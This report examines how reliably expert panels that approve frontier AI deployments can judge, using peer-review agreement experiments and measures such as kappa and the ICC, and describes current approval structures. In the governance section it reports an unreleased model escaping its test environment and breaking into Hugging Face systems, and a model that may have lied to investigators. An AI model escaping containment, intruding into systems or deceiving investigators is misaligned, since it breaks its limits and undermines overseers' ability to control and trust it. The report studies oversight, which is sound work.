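# What the unreliability of peer review implies for panels that approve high-stakes AI deployments

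## How AI deployments are approved, and how agreement among judges is measured

Before a company releases a powerful AI model, a small group of people usually judges whether the model is safe enough. The group may consist of the company's own staff, government officials or outside researchers, and it increasingly relies on AI systems to read part of the evidence. This report calls any such group a deployment panel, even if it only advises, or if some or all of its members are AI systems. An evaluator is a panel member or an outside expert who advises the panel.

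How much trust a panel's verdict deserves depends partly on how often a second, equally qualified panel, working independently from the same evidence, would reach the same verdict. If the two panels would nearly always agree, the verdict follows from the evidence, or at least from habits of judgment that all such experts share. If they would agree little more often than expected by chance, given how often each panel approves models, then the model's release depended on who happened to sit on the panel.

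Nobody appears to have published that experiment for AI deployments. Researchers have run versions of it on peer review, in which scientists judge each other's papers and grant applications, and found large disagreement between equally qualified groups of reviewers. Peer review is relevant here because it is the best-measured case of small expert groups judging complex technical work. The finding may not carry over to AI deployments. Some people think the studies overstate the noise in peer review, and others think safety decisions differ too much from editorial ones for the figures to transfer.

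### What a panel receives

Ideally, a deployment decision is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written safety cases, but AI developers are only starting to. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and graded feedback). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it is hard to argue as rigorously about AI as about aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

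The closest established equivalent is the pair of reports that OpenAI's staff prepare under the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rulebook for severe risks. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A Capabilities Report gives the results of automated tests. For each test, the company decides in advance what score would indicate danger. One such danger is that the model could help a person with only basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A Safeguards Report lists the ways the harm could occur and the protections against each, gives evidence of how well those protections work, and estimates the remaining risk.

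In such a report, a company might typically argue that malicious users cannot cause severe harm with its model because the model refuses dangerous requests and withstands jailbreaks (inputs that trick a model past its refusals). It might add that if some users do get through, monitoring will catch them before the harm grows large. As evidence, the company might report how much effort hired attackers needed to jailbreak the model and what share of planted attacks the monitors detected. The evaluator has to decide how well hired attackers represent determined criminals, whether the two protections would fail together, and whether the remaining risk is small enough.

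The standard for "small enough" is qualitative. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold rests on "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. Two careful people can read the same report and disagree about whether the safeguards are sufficient, because they estimate the risk differently or tolerate different amounts of it. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers, urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Numerical thresholds would help more with differences in tolerance than with differences in estimation, since somebody still has to judge whether a given model falls above or below the number.

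### Who judges deployments at the end of 2026

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different departments, advises on deployments. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and also appoints the chair. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

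Under the framework, the chair makes any final decision that the SAG needs. The framework does not specify the group's size or a voting rule. So when members disagree, the group's recommendation may depend on one person's judgment, and the other members provide less protection against that person's errors than a list of members would suggest.

These rules date from April 2025, and parts of them are being replaced. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, sets out its newer practice. According to a detailed summary by the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a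 model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. The SAG may check the decisions at each stage, and the board committee oversees them. If staff disagree about whether to make a safety incident public, which is a separate question from deployment, the SAG decides.

None of this appears to have changed who makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law, refers readers to the 2025 text for the details of deployment governance. In September OpenAI applied that framework to Astra, the first model it placed at its highest level of cyber capability. After delaying parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen protections, OpenAI announced that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of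 severe harm.

Critics want the panel to have more power. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI end leadership's ability to override the SAG. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) writes that the board committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval, including a right to halt releases. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode told Fortune (2025) that the commitments around that committee could matter a great deal or could "just be the words on paper". The argument for the present arrangement is that one identifiable person answers for each decision and an advisory group cannot stall an urgent one. But that arrangement calls into question the reliability of the whole procedure, including the chief executive, and not just that of the panel.

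OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, names four organisations whose staff will examine the company's safety work from within: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI still makes the decisions. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Because the four organisations study different aspects of safety, readers will not be able to tell from their reports how often two of them would reach the same verdict on the same claim, which matters more for measuring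 agreement than the limits on access.

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models and has outside organisations review them. These reviewers give an opinion, but the company decides whether to release the model. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits but criticises it for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. NPR reports that Anthropic has also said it will bring in embedded evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that most developers have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions and keep discretion at the key points.

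Governments have also set up their own bodies, but few of them approve deployments. The United States has a voluntary federal framework for reviewing models before release, but the government has not published it, so outsiders cannot tell how many officials judge a model or what happens when they disagree.

SB 813, a California bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would give the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to certify independent verification organisations, which could then test frontier models. The Assembly agreed to the final amendments on 30 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The article, dated 5 September, reports that the legislature passed the bill but does not report that the governor signed it. It also does not specify how many organisations would evaluate each model or what would happen if two certified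 organisations reached opposite conclusions about the same model.

The European Union has disclosed more about its scientific panel of independent experts than OpenAI has about the SAG. According to The Next Web, the panel came into being on 1 June 2026 with 60 members, at least 80% of them from the EU and associated European states and no more than three from any one country. The panel does not approve releases, but it can issue a "qualified alert" when a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at Union level, which lets the European Commission use its investigative powers. Even without a majority, a third of the members (20 people if all seats are full) can ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer.

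### Reliability, validity and the two kinds of error

Reliability is how consistently independent judges or panels give the same verdict on the same item. Validity is how well their verdicts match what they are supposed to judge, in this case whether the model is safe enough. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since two panels that approve every model agree perfectly but would also approve any dangerous ones.

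Disagreement between two panels sets a minimum for their average error rate. Suppose each model is in fact either safe enough or not. Whenever the panels split over a model, one of them is wrong, so if they split on 10% of models, their error rates must average at least 5%. The average could be much higher, because both panels may be wrong about models on which they agree. This reasoning assumes that the panels share a standard. If one accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster and the other does not, they can split without either having misread the evidence. The remedy is then to settle the standard before hiring more evaluators.

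Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same item. For example, two equally qualified evaluators may disagree about whether a report is adequate because one of them has had a bad week. Averaging over more evaluators reduces noise, but it does not reduce bias, which is an error that the judges share. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how bias could enter. METR relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. A version of the same model had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had lied to them, The Next Web reports. If ten teams had used the same model, any slant in its summaries would have reached all ten. Errors are correlated when several judges tend to make mistakes on the same items, and a large panel with strongly correlated errors may be little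 better than a small one.

A panel can err by approving a deployment that is too dangerous (a false approval) or by blocking or delaying one that is safe enough (a false refusal). For a given quality of evidence, a stricter standard produces fewer false approvals but more false refusals. Some of OpenAI's published rules deliberately lean towards caution. The company says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. When its monitoring flags a running process, the process halts unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

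The two errors are also hard to count. A false refusal usually goes undetected because nobody sees how the blocked model would have behaved. A false approval may go undetected for years, since a release with a one-in-a-hundred chance of catastrophe will turn out fine ninety-nine times out of a hundred. The practical reason for studying agreement is that reliability can be measured within a month by having two panels judge the same safety cases, whereas problems with validity may not become apparent until a disaster happens.

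### Percent agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two panels give the same verdict, but it is easy to misread. In each of the two invented examples below, panels A and B separately judge the same 20 models.

| | Nearly all approved | Evenly split |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both panels approve | 18 | 9 |
| Only A approves | 1 | 1 |
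| Only B approves | 1 | 1 |
| Both panels refuse | 0 | 9 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |
| Intraclass correlation | −0.03 | 0.81 |

Percent agreement is 90% in both columns. In the left column, each panel refused one model, but they refused different models, so they never agreed that a model was dangerous. In the right column, panel A refused ten models, and panel B refused nine of the same ten.

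Cohen's kappa, which carries the name of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, separates the two situations by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the panels would agree if each ignored the evidence and approved at its usual rate. On the left that rate is 95%, so both panels would approve 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of models and both would refuse 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, which makes chance agreement 90.5%. The observed agreement is 90%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. On the right each panel approves half the models, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

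A deployment panel that approves nearly everything belongs in the left-hand column. If a developer reported 90% agreement between two such panels, that would be almost no evidence of whether they can recognise the same dangerous model.

Those who think that low agreement figures exaggerate the problem are right that a low kappa can reflect a lopsided set of cases as well as poor judges. Suppose two panels each reach the correct verdict 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If half the models they see are dangerous, their kappa is 0.81. If only one in twenty is dangerous, the same panels have a kappa of about 0.45. Kappa is also unstable when refusals are rare. If panel B in the left-hand column refused one more model, the one that panel A refused, kappa would rise from −0.05 to 0.64. When there are few refusals, a report should therefore give the raw counts beside kappa, especially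 the number of models that both panels refused.

Measuring agreement also requires choosing how to categorize verdicts. OpenAI's SAG can ask for more evaluation instead of approving or refusing. If one panel refuses a model and another asks for more testing, they agree if we count whether the model was held back, but disagree if we compare exact verdicts. Published agreement figures depend on such choices more than their apparent precision suggests.

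Kappa suits yes-or-no verdicts. For scores, such as a reviewer's mark for a grant application or an evaluator's rating of risk from 0 to 10, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items and not from the raters:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters of the same item)

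If the variance between models is 4 and the variance among evaluators' ratings of the same model is also 4, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5. Half the variance in ratings then comes from differences between models and half from differences between evaluators. The last row of the table applies the ICC to votes, with approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and the results are close to kappa.

The ICC also depends on which items the judges see. Suppose a developer's internal tests remove the obviously dangerous models, so that the variance between the remaining ones falls from 4 to 1. The ICC drops to 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, even though the evaluators are exactly as careful as before. This may explain some of the low figures from peer review, where reviewers see only applications that have passed an initial screening. But a deployment panel may well face the same narrow range, since a developer has little reason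 to submit a model that it expects the panel to refuse. In that case, the low ICC reflects a real difficulty for the evaluators, because the remaining differences between models are small compared with the differences between the evaluators themselves.

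## Experiments in which two committees judged the same papers

The organisers of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, have twice run the two-panel experiment on a tenth of their submissions. Computer scientists treat acceptance at NeurIPS much as other fields treat publication in a leading journal. Several reviewers score each paper and write reports, the authors reply, and the reviewers discuss the paper. A more senior researcher, the area chair, then recommends acceptance or rejection.

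### The 2014 experiment

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees review each one. They divided the reviewers between the committees at random, with some manual adjustment so that both had experts in every field. Beforehand, Cortes predicted that the committees would split on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. Four papers dropped out. Lawrence (2024), in *Revisiting the Revisit of the 2014 NeurIPS Experiment*, gives the results for the other 166:

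| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees split on 43 papers, or 25.9%. If each had accepted the same number of papers but chosen them at random, they would have split on about 39%, so kappa is 0.33. The sample is small, so the confidence interval is wide. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 19.2% to 32.6% for the split rate.

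Cortes and Lawrence later estimated how much of the disagreement came from the reviewers. They modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers perceive, an offset for how harsh or generous the reviewer generally is, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's opinion of that paper. In Lawrence's fit to the conference's scores, the variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Chairs can correct for harshness, after which about half the remaining variation is subjective, as Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*. Without the correction, the intraclass correlation of a single score is 1.28 / (1.28 + 0.24 + 1.27), or 0.46.

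Even that estimate probably makes the reviewers look more reliable than they were. If the model were right, the average of three corrected scores from one committee would correlate at about 0.75 with the average from the other (1 would mean the averages moved in perfect step, 0 that they were unrelated). The actual correlation was 0.55. A likely reason is that reviewers on the same committee read each other's reports before they settled their scores. Some of the agreement that the model attributes to a paper's quality would then come from reviewers influencing each other, and would not extend to the other committee.

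Cortes and Lawrence also compared the scores with citations seven years later. They found no correlation among accepted papers, but among rejected papers, many of which had since appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is one of the few tests of validity in this literature, but it is weak because accepted papers occupy a narrow range of scores, which shrinks any correlation, and because citations reflect how fashionable a topic is as well as how good the work is.

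### The 2021 experiment

By 2021 NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions and more than 8,000 reviewers, and many researchers complained that growth had made its decisions more arbitrary. That year's program chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), tested the complaint in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They chose 10% of submissions at random and made two copies of each. They assigned each paper two area chairs and twice the usual number of reviewers, then split them at random between the copies. The two area chairs reported to different senior area chairs. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed, which was an improvement on the 2014 experiment, where area chairs knew which papers were duplicates.

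The authors did know. They received both sets of reviews, with instructions to answer each independently. By then 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review, and the results cover those:

| | Committee B accepts | Committee B does not accept |
|---|---:|---:|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 |
| Committee A does not accept | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0%. On average they accepted 22.7%, and two committees that accepted papers at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1%. Kappa is therefore 0.34, almost the same as in 2014. The conference had grown more than fivefold and was not measurably less reliable, although the 2014 sample is too small to rule out a moderate change.

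### How 23% and 50.6% describe the same papers

People more often quote another result from 2021, that the other committee rejected 50.6% of accepted papers. This figure is higher than 23% because it is a share of acceptances rather than of all papers, but both figures are based on the same 203 split papers. A paper that both committees accepted counts as two acceptances and a split paper counts as one, so the committees made 2 × 99 + 203 = 401 acceptances. The other committee disagreed with 203 of these (50.6%). The committees also made 2 × 580 + 203 = 1,363 decisions against a paper (counting withdrawals), and the other committee disagreed with 203 of those (14.9%).

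In general:

share of acceptances contradicted = split rate / (2 × acceptance rate)

Half the split rate of 0.230, divided by the acceptance rate of 0.227, gives 0.51, the share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected. This share is high because acceptance is the rarer verdict at NeurIPS. For a deployment panel that approves most of what it sees, refusal is the rarer verdict, so the closest counterpart to the NeurIPS figure of 50.6% is the share of refusals that a second panel would have approved. That share was 100% for the two invented panels that each refused a different model. The NeurIPS result therefore doesn't imply that a second panel would reverse half of all approvals.

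### Confident contradictions, ethics flags and fatal flaws

On 24 papers, both committees were unanimous but reached opposite decisions. These were 12% of the papers they disagreed on and 2.7% of all the papers. Anyone who saw only one committee would have had no sign that the decision was contestable. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not report how often the committees were unanimous overall, so we can't calculate how often the other committee unanimously disagreed with a unanimous decision. But the result is a reason for a chief executive not to treat a safety group's unanimity as proof that the evidence is clear.

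Agreement was much worse on ethics. Reviewers could tick a box to send a paper to specialists in research ethics, for example because it used personal data without consent. This is closer to safety screening than the main decision is, since the reviewer is looking for an uncommon hazard rather than ranking merit. Of the 882 papers, reviewers of one set of copies flagged 23 and reviewers of the other set flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have put about 0.6 papers on both, so the flags carried some information. The two groups agreed on 95.6% of papers, but kappa was only 0.11.

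The low figure partly reflects poor instructions. Bengio, Raji and colleagues report in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that reviewers were unsure what to flag, and some flagged papers for badly presented results. Across the whole conference, 97% of flagged papers had a flag from only one reviewer. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found papers that reviewers should have flagged, including some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The reviewers had missed these problems because they were mostly attending to other things.

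The ethics specialists did better. Most of the flagged papers had two specialist reviewers, who disagreed about whether there was an ethical issue on about 26% of these papers. Since they saw an issue about half the time, that corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5. They disagreed more often, on about 35% of papers, about whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. If deployment panels behave similarly, they will agree more often on whether a model has a dangerous capability than on whether the developer has dealt with it. The comparison is loose, though, because these specialists could read each other's comments and saw only papers that somebody had already flagged.

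NeurIPS accepted a duplicated paper if either committee recommended it, unless the paper had a "fatal flaw", such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. Four papers that one committee had accepted were rejected for such a flaw. For two more, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers on conditions that the committees set together. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a careful committee can recommend a paper with a disqualifying error, and that committees can disagree about how serious an error is.

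### Stricter thresholds

NeurIPS picks a few accepted papers for talks ("orals") and short talks ("spotlights"), and presents the rest as posters. Area chairs also mark recommendations that could move up or down a category. Beygelzimer and colleagues used these labels to work out what would have happened under stricter and looser standards:

| Papers the conference accepts | Acceptance rate | Split decisions | Acceptances the other committee contradicts | Improvement over chance |
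|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 5.4% | 88.9% | 8% |
| All except posters marked as able to move down | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63.2% | 25% |
| Actual recommendations | 22.7% | 23.0% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Also rejections marked as able to move up | 34.4% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

(The first row follows from the counts: the committees chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and agreed on 3. The published split rate, 5.8%, does not match those counts.)

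The last column is the proportion by which the split rate falls below the rate for random committees, which is nearly the same as kappa. Under the strictest standard, the committees split on very few papers only because they accept very few, and they barely agree on which to accept. This may be partly because chairs choose talks for broad interest as well as quality, and interest is a matter of taste. The committees agreed somewhat more about the papers at the very top of the list. Between them they picked six papers as orals, and in each case the other committee accepted the paper as a poster.

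By analogy, a stricter deployment panel would give developers more reason to complain that approval is a matter of luck, but it would not necessarily make the public less safe. Under the strictest standard above, the other committee would have accepted only 48 of the 1,710 rejected copies (2.8%), compared with 14.9% under the standard actually used. A strict panel lets fewer doubtful cases through even if its choice among the good ones is close to arbitrary. This protection weakens if a developer can keep resubmitting a refused model, since each resubmission is another chance to get a lenient panel.

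### How much of the disagreement was about borderline papers

The split rate counts a hesitant acceptance and a hesitant rejection as a full disagreement. If we instead count them as agreement wherever an area chair had marked the decision as reversible, the split rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%, or about 141 papers. This fairly corrects the impression that experts flatly contradict each other on a quarter of papers. But we cannot compare the 16.0% with the 35.1% expected by chance, because random committees would also split less often under this rule.

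After the decisions, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had reached different decisions, and asked what they thought of the difference. In 48% of answers, the chair said that the paper was borderline and there had been no real disagreement. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% the chair thought the other committee had been right. The answers covered 99 of the 203 papers, and both committees replied for only 18, so the 48% mostly reflects one side of each dispute and includes only chairs who chose to answer.

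The chairs' comments described three kinds of disagreement. Sometimes the paper was close to the threshold and one committee happened to be more generous, which one area chair called "noise on the decision frontier". In other cases, experts disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how much its limitations mattered, sometimes within the same committee as well. Sometimes one committee had found a significant problem that the other had not, such as an incorrect proof, a flaw in the method or very similar earlier work.

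These sources of disagreement call for different remedies in a deployment panel. More evaluators help with variation in generosity, and an agreed standard helps with disputes over how much risk is tolerable. But when one evaluator has found a real flaw in a safety case, averaging is harmful, because four colleagues who overlooked the flaw should not outvote the one who found it. Beygelzimer and colleagues do not say how many splits involved a missed problem, but such cases may be common. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same reviews claim by claim and found that only about a third of reviewers' claims also came up in the other committee.

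A borderline verdict also has more serious consequences when the decision is whether to release a model. Two panels may each consider a model a toss-up and still reach opposite verdicts. A conference can tolerate this because an unlucky paper can go to another venue, but a developer either releases the model or does not.

### What the NeurIPS design leaves uncertain

Disagreement in the 2021 experiment was probably inflated because authors sometimes put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy seemed more likely to be accepted. For 50 papers, they replied only on the copy with the higher scores. The conference accepted just two of those 50, so complete neglect of one copy can explain very few of the 203 split decisions. Nobody knows how much difference less thorough replies made. Duplicated papers had a lower average acceptance rate than other papers (22.7% against 25.8%),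 and authors' behaviour may be the reason.

The analysis counted withdrawn papers as agreements, which had the opposite effect. Authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their reviews. Among the 764 papers that both committees decided on, Huang calculates a split rate of 26.6%. Excluding the withdrawn papers lowers kappa from 0.34 to 0.31, so counting them makes little difference to agreement beyond chance.

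Both experiments took place at the same conference. Huang used public review scores to simulate second committees for ICLR, another large machine learning conference, and estimated that they would have changed 20% to 25% of decisions between 2017 and 2025. These figures may be too low. When Huang checked the method against NeurIPS 2021, assuming four reviewers per paper, it gave a split rate of 21.9%, compared with 26.6% in the real experiment.

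A more basic limit is that the two committees came from the same community, filled in the same forms and followed the same instructions. Any prejudice that machine learning researchers share would have raised agreement without improving any decisions. Lawrence concludes that inconsistent errors are better than consistent ones. He has a point about conferences, because an unusual paper that every committee wrongly rejected would never be published, whereas inconsistent committees give it another chance. The argument is weaker for dangerous models, because a safety process should be slow to give them another chance at approval.

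### A smaller conference and an older study of grants

In 2018 Hannah Bast, a computer scientist who chaired one track of the European Symposium on Algorithms (ESA), had two committees of 12 judge all 51 submissions. Her slides, *The ESA 2018 Track B Experiment* (Bast, 2019), show that each committee accepted 11 papers and that together they accepted 15, so they agreed on 7 acceptances and split on 8 papers. Kappa is 0.54, clearly higher than at NeurIPS, but with so few papers a single swapped acceptance would change it by about 0.12.

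The committees agreed mostly on which papers were weak. In a later article in Communications of the ACM, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, Bast reports that one committee clearly rejected 20 papers and the other 17, and that neither considered accepting a paper the other had clearly rejected. Nine papers were clear acceptances for one committee or the other, but the other committee rejected four of them. One paper got the highest score from every reviewer on one committee, while the other committee doubted that its results meant much. This pattern matches what Cortes and Lawrence concluded from citations. Deployment panels can't count on similar agreement to screen out dangerous models, because a well-staffed developer can write a competent safety case for one.

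Bast thinks the agreement between ESA's two committees is near the upper limit for a computer science conference. The community is close-knit, the committees had similar mixes of members and followed the same detailed procedure, and she followed up with members who stopped replying. Small expert panels could copy most of these features, though nobody has tested which of them helped.

The best-known early study of this kind, published in *Science* in 1981 by Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon, examined 150 grant applications to the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The applications were in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics, and the NSF had funded half of them. About four new reviewers rated each application, and their ratings would have reversed 25% of the funding decisions. The researchers concluded that funding depended about half on the application's merits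 and the applicant, and about half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

A split rate of 25% is almost identical to that of NeurIPS 2014, but it represents better agreement, because the NSF had funded half the sample and NeurIPS accepted only about a quarter:

| Study | Items | Approval rate | Split decisions | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| NSF grants, 1981 | 150 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.50 |
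| NeurIPS 2014 | 166 | 26% | 26% | 39% | 0.33 |
| ESA 2018 | 51 | 22% | 16% | 34% | 0.54 |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 882 | 23% | 23% | 35% | 0.34 |

In *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1985) objected to the word "reversals" because no second body ever made funding decisions. Cole and his colleagues ranked the 50 proposals in each field by average rating, once for each set of reviewers, and counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The NSF officials who made the actual decisions also read the reviewers' comments, and they chose from all the applications, not from a sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. In economics, a panel had advised them too, and the study did not repeat that step. The new reviewers also knew that their ratings had no consequences.

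Harnad is right that the 25% is not a measured rate of changed decisions, and the kappa of 0.50 in the table has the same problem. The study did measure the correlation between the two sets of average ratings, which was 0.60 to 0.66 depending on the field. At NeurIPS it was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021. In three studies over forty years, in fields as different as economics and machine learning, the average scores of two small groups of reviewers correlated at roughly 0.6. Harnad considered a correlation of that size respectable, and added that some disagreement among scientists is informative and even essential. A funding agency with many grants to give can take that view because it can back several rival opinions at once, but a deployment panel has one model to judge. At a correlation of 0.6, one group's average score predicts only about 36% of the variation in the other's.

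## Agreement and discussion on grant panels

A correlation of about 0.6 between small groups of reviewers means modest agreement, but the best-known study of medical grants in the United States found no agreement. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 reviewers judge 25 real applications under the usual instructions. An NIH reviewer lists an application's strengths and weaknesses and gives it an overall score from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).

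The reviewers did not agree in either their scores or their written critiques. The estimated intraclass correlation was exactly zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Pier and colleagues concluded that the result of a review seemed to depend more on who reviewed the application than on the research it proposed.

They also compared each reviewer's critique with its score. Each reviewer gave worse scores when they listed more weaknesses, but different reviewers turned the same number of strengths and weaknesses into different scores. In one of the project's mock meetings, a panel member told a reviewer that his lukewarm summary sounded more like a 5 than the 4 he had given. He replied that he had given the better score to encourage the applicants to try again. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, found something similar when they gave reviewers invented critiques to score.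 A reviewer's general leniency helped to predict the score, but their tolerance of risk did not.

Two evaluators could therefore find the same gaps in a safety case and still reach opposite verdicts. A deployment panel can reduce this disagreement by agreeing beforehand on what follows from a given finding, for example that an untested safeguard counts as no safeguard. Such rules would not have been enough for the reviewers in Pier's study, who also disagreed about what the applications' strengths and weaknesses were.

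### Comparing only good applications

NIH eventually funded all 25 of these applications, some only after revision. *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) objected that reviewers will always appear to disagree badly when researchers show them only good applications. Statisticians call this range restriction.

For example, imagine eight applications whose true merits are 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 points. Every reviewer misses the true merit by two points, and is equally likely to be too generous or too harsh. The variance due to reviewers is then 2² = 4, whichever applications they read. The variance in merit depends on which applications we include:

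| Applications compared | Variance in merit | Variance due to reviewers | ICC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All eight (3 to 10) | 5.25 | 4 | 5.25 / 9.25 = 0.57 |
| Best four (7 to 10) | 1.25 | 4 | 1.25 / 5.25 = 0.24 |
| Best two (9 and 10) | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 / 4.25 = 0.06 |

A study can report an ICC of exactly zero when the true ICC is slightly higher. The usual method measures how far the applications' average scores differ, then subtracts the differences that reviewers' disagreement would produce by itself. With two or three reviewers per application, chance can leave nothing after the subtraction, and the software reports zero. In the example that Erosheva and colleagues use to demonstrate this, the error is small because the true ICC of a single score is only about 0.04.

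Two datasets cover the full range of submissions and include the scores reviewers gave before any discussion. One has 2,076 NIH applications, and the other has 72 reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). The intraclass correlation (ICC) of one reviewer's score was 0.34 at NIH and 0.37 at AIBS. For the average of three reviewers, it was 0.61 and 0.64, which a common rule of thumb for psychological tests classes as "good". With only the best two-thirds of the applications included, the estimates fell to zero in both datasets.

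That last result exaggerates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to rank the applications and to measure agreement. Removing applications with low average scores greatly reduces the differences between the averages, but leaves reviewers' disagreement about each remaining application unchanged. Suppose merit and reviewers' errors both follow bell curves and the full-range ICC is 0.34. Keeping the best 70% of applications and reusing their scores would give an estimated ICC of about 0.08, whereas new reviewers judging the same applications would have an ICC of about 0.26.

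Pier's reviewers were new in this sense, since NIH had chosen the applications through earlier reviews. Erosheva and colleagues put the sample at roughly the top 18% of submissions. On the same assumptions, we would expect an ICC of 0.10 if NIH had identified the best 18% perfectly, and 0.21 if its selection was only as accurate as the average score of three reviewers. The upper end of Pier's confidence interval, 0.14, lies between the two. So range restriction explains much of the drop from 0.34, but all of it only if NIH's selection was very accurate.

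Pier's result therefore shows only that one more reviewer's score carried little information among applications strong enough to compete for money, not that reviewers cannot tell good research from bad. The full-range figures show that reviewers can recognise weak applications, but not whether they can choose reliably between strong ones. Erosheva and colleagues themselves doubt that the present system is the best way to make fine distinctions near the top. They suggest that reviewers might do better if agencies asked them to compare strong applications directly, which neither study tested.

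*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found a similar pattern in grant reviews. Pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of the gap comes from the researchers' cutoff for funding, which fell between "excellent" and "good". Two reviewers who gave an application those ratings counted as disagreeing, while two who rated it "fair" and "deficient" counted as agreeing to reject it.

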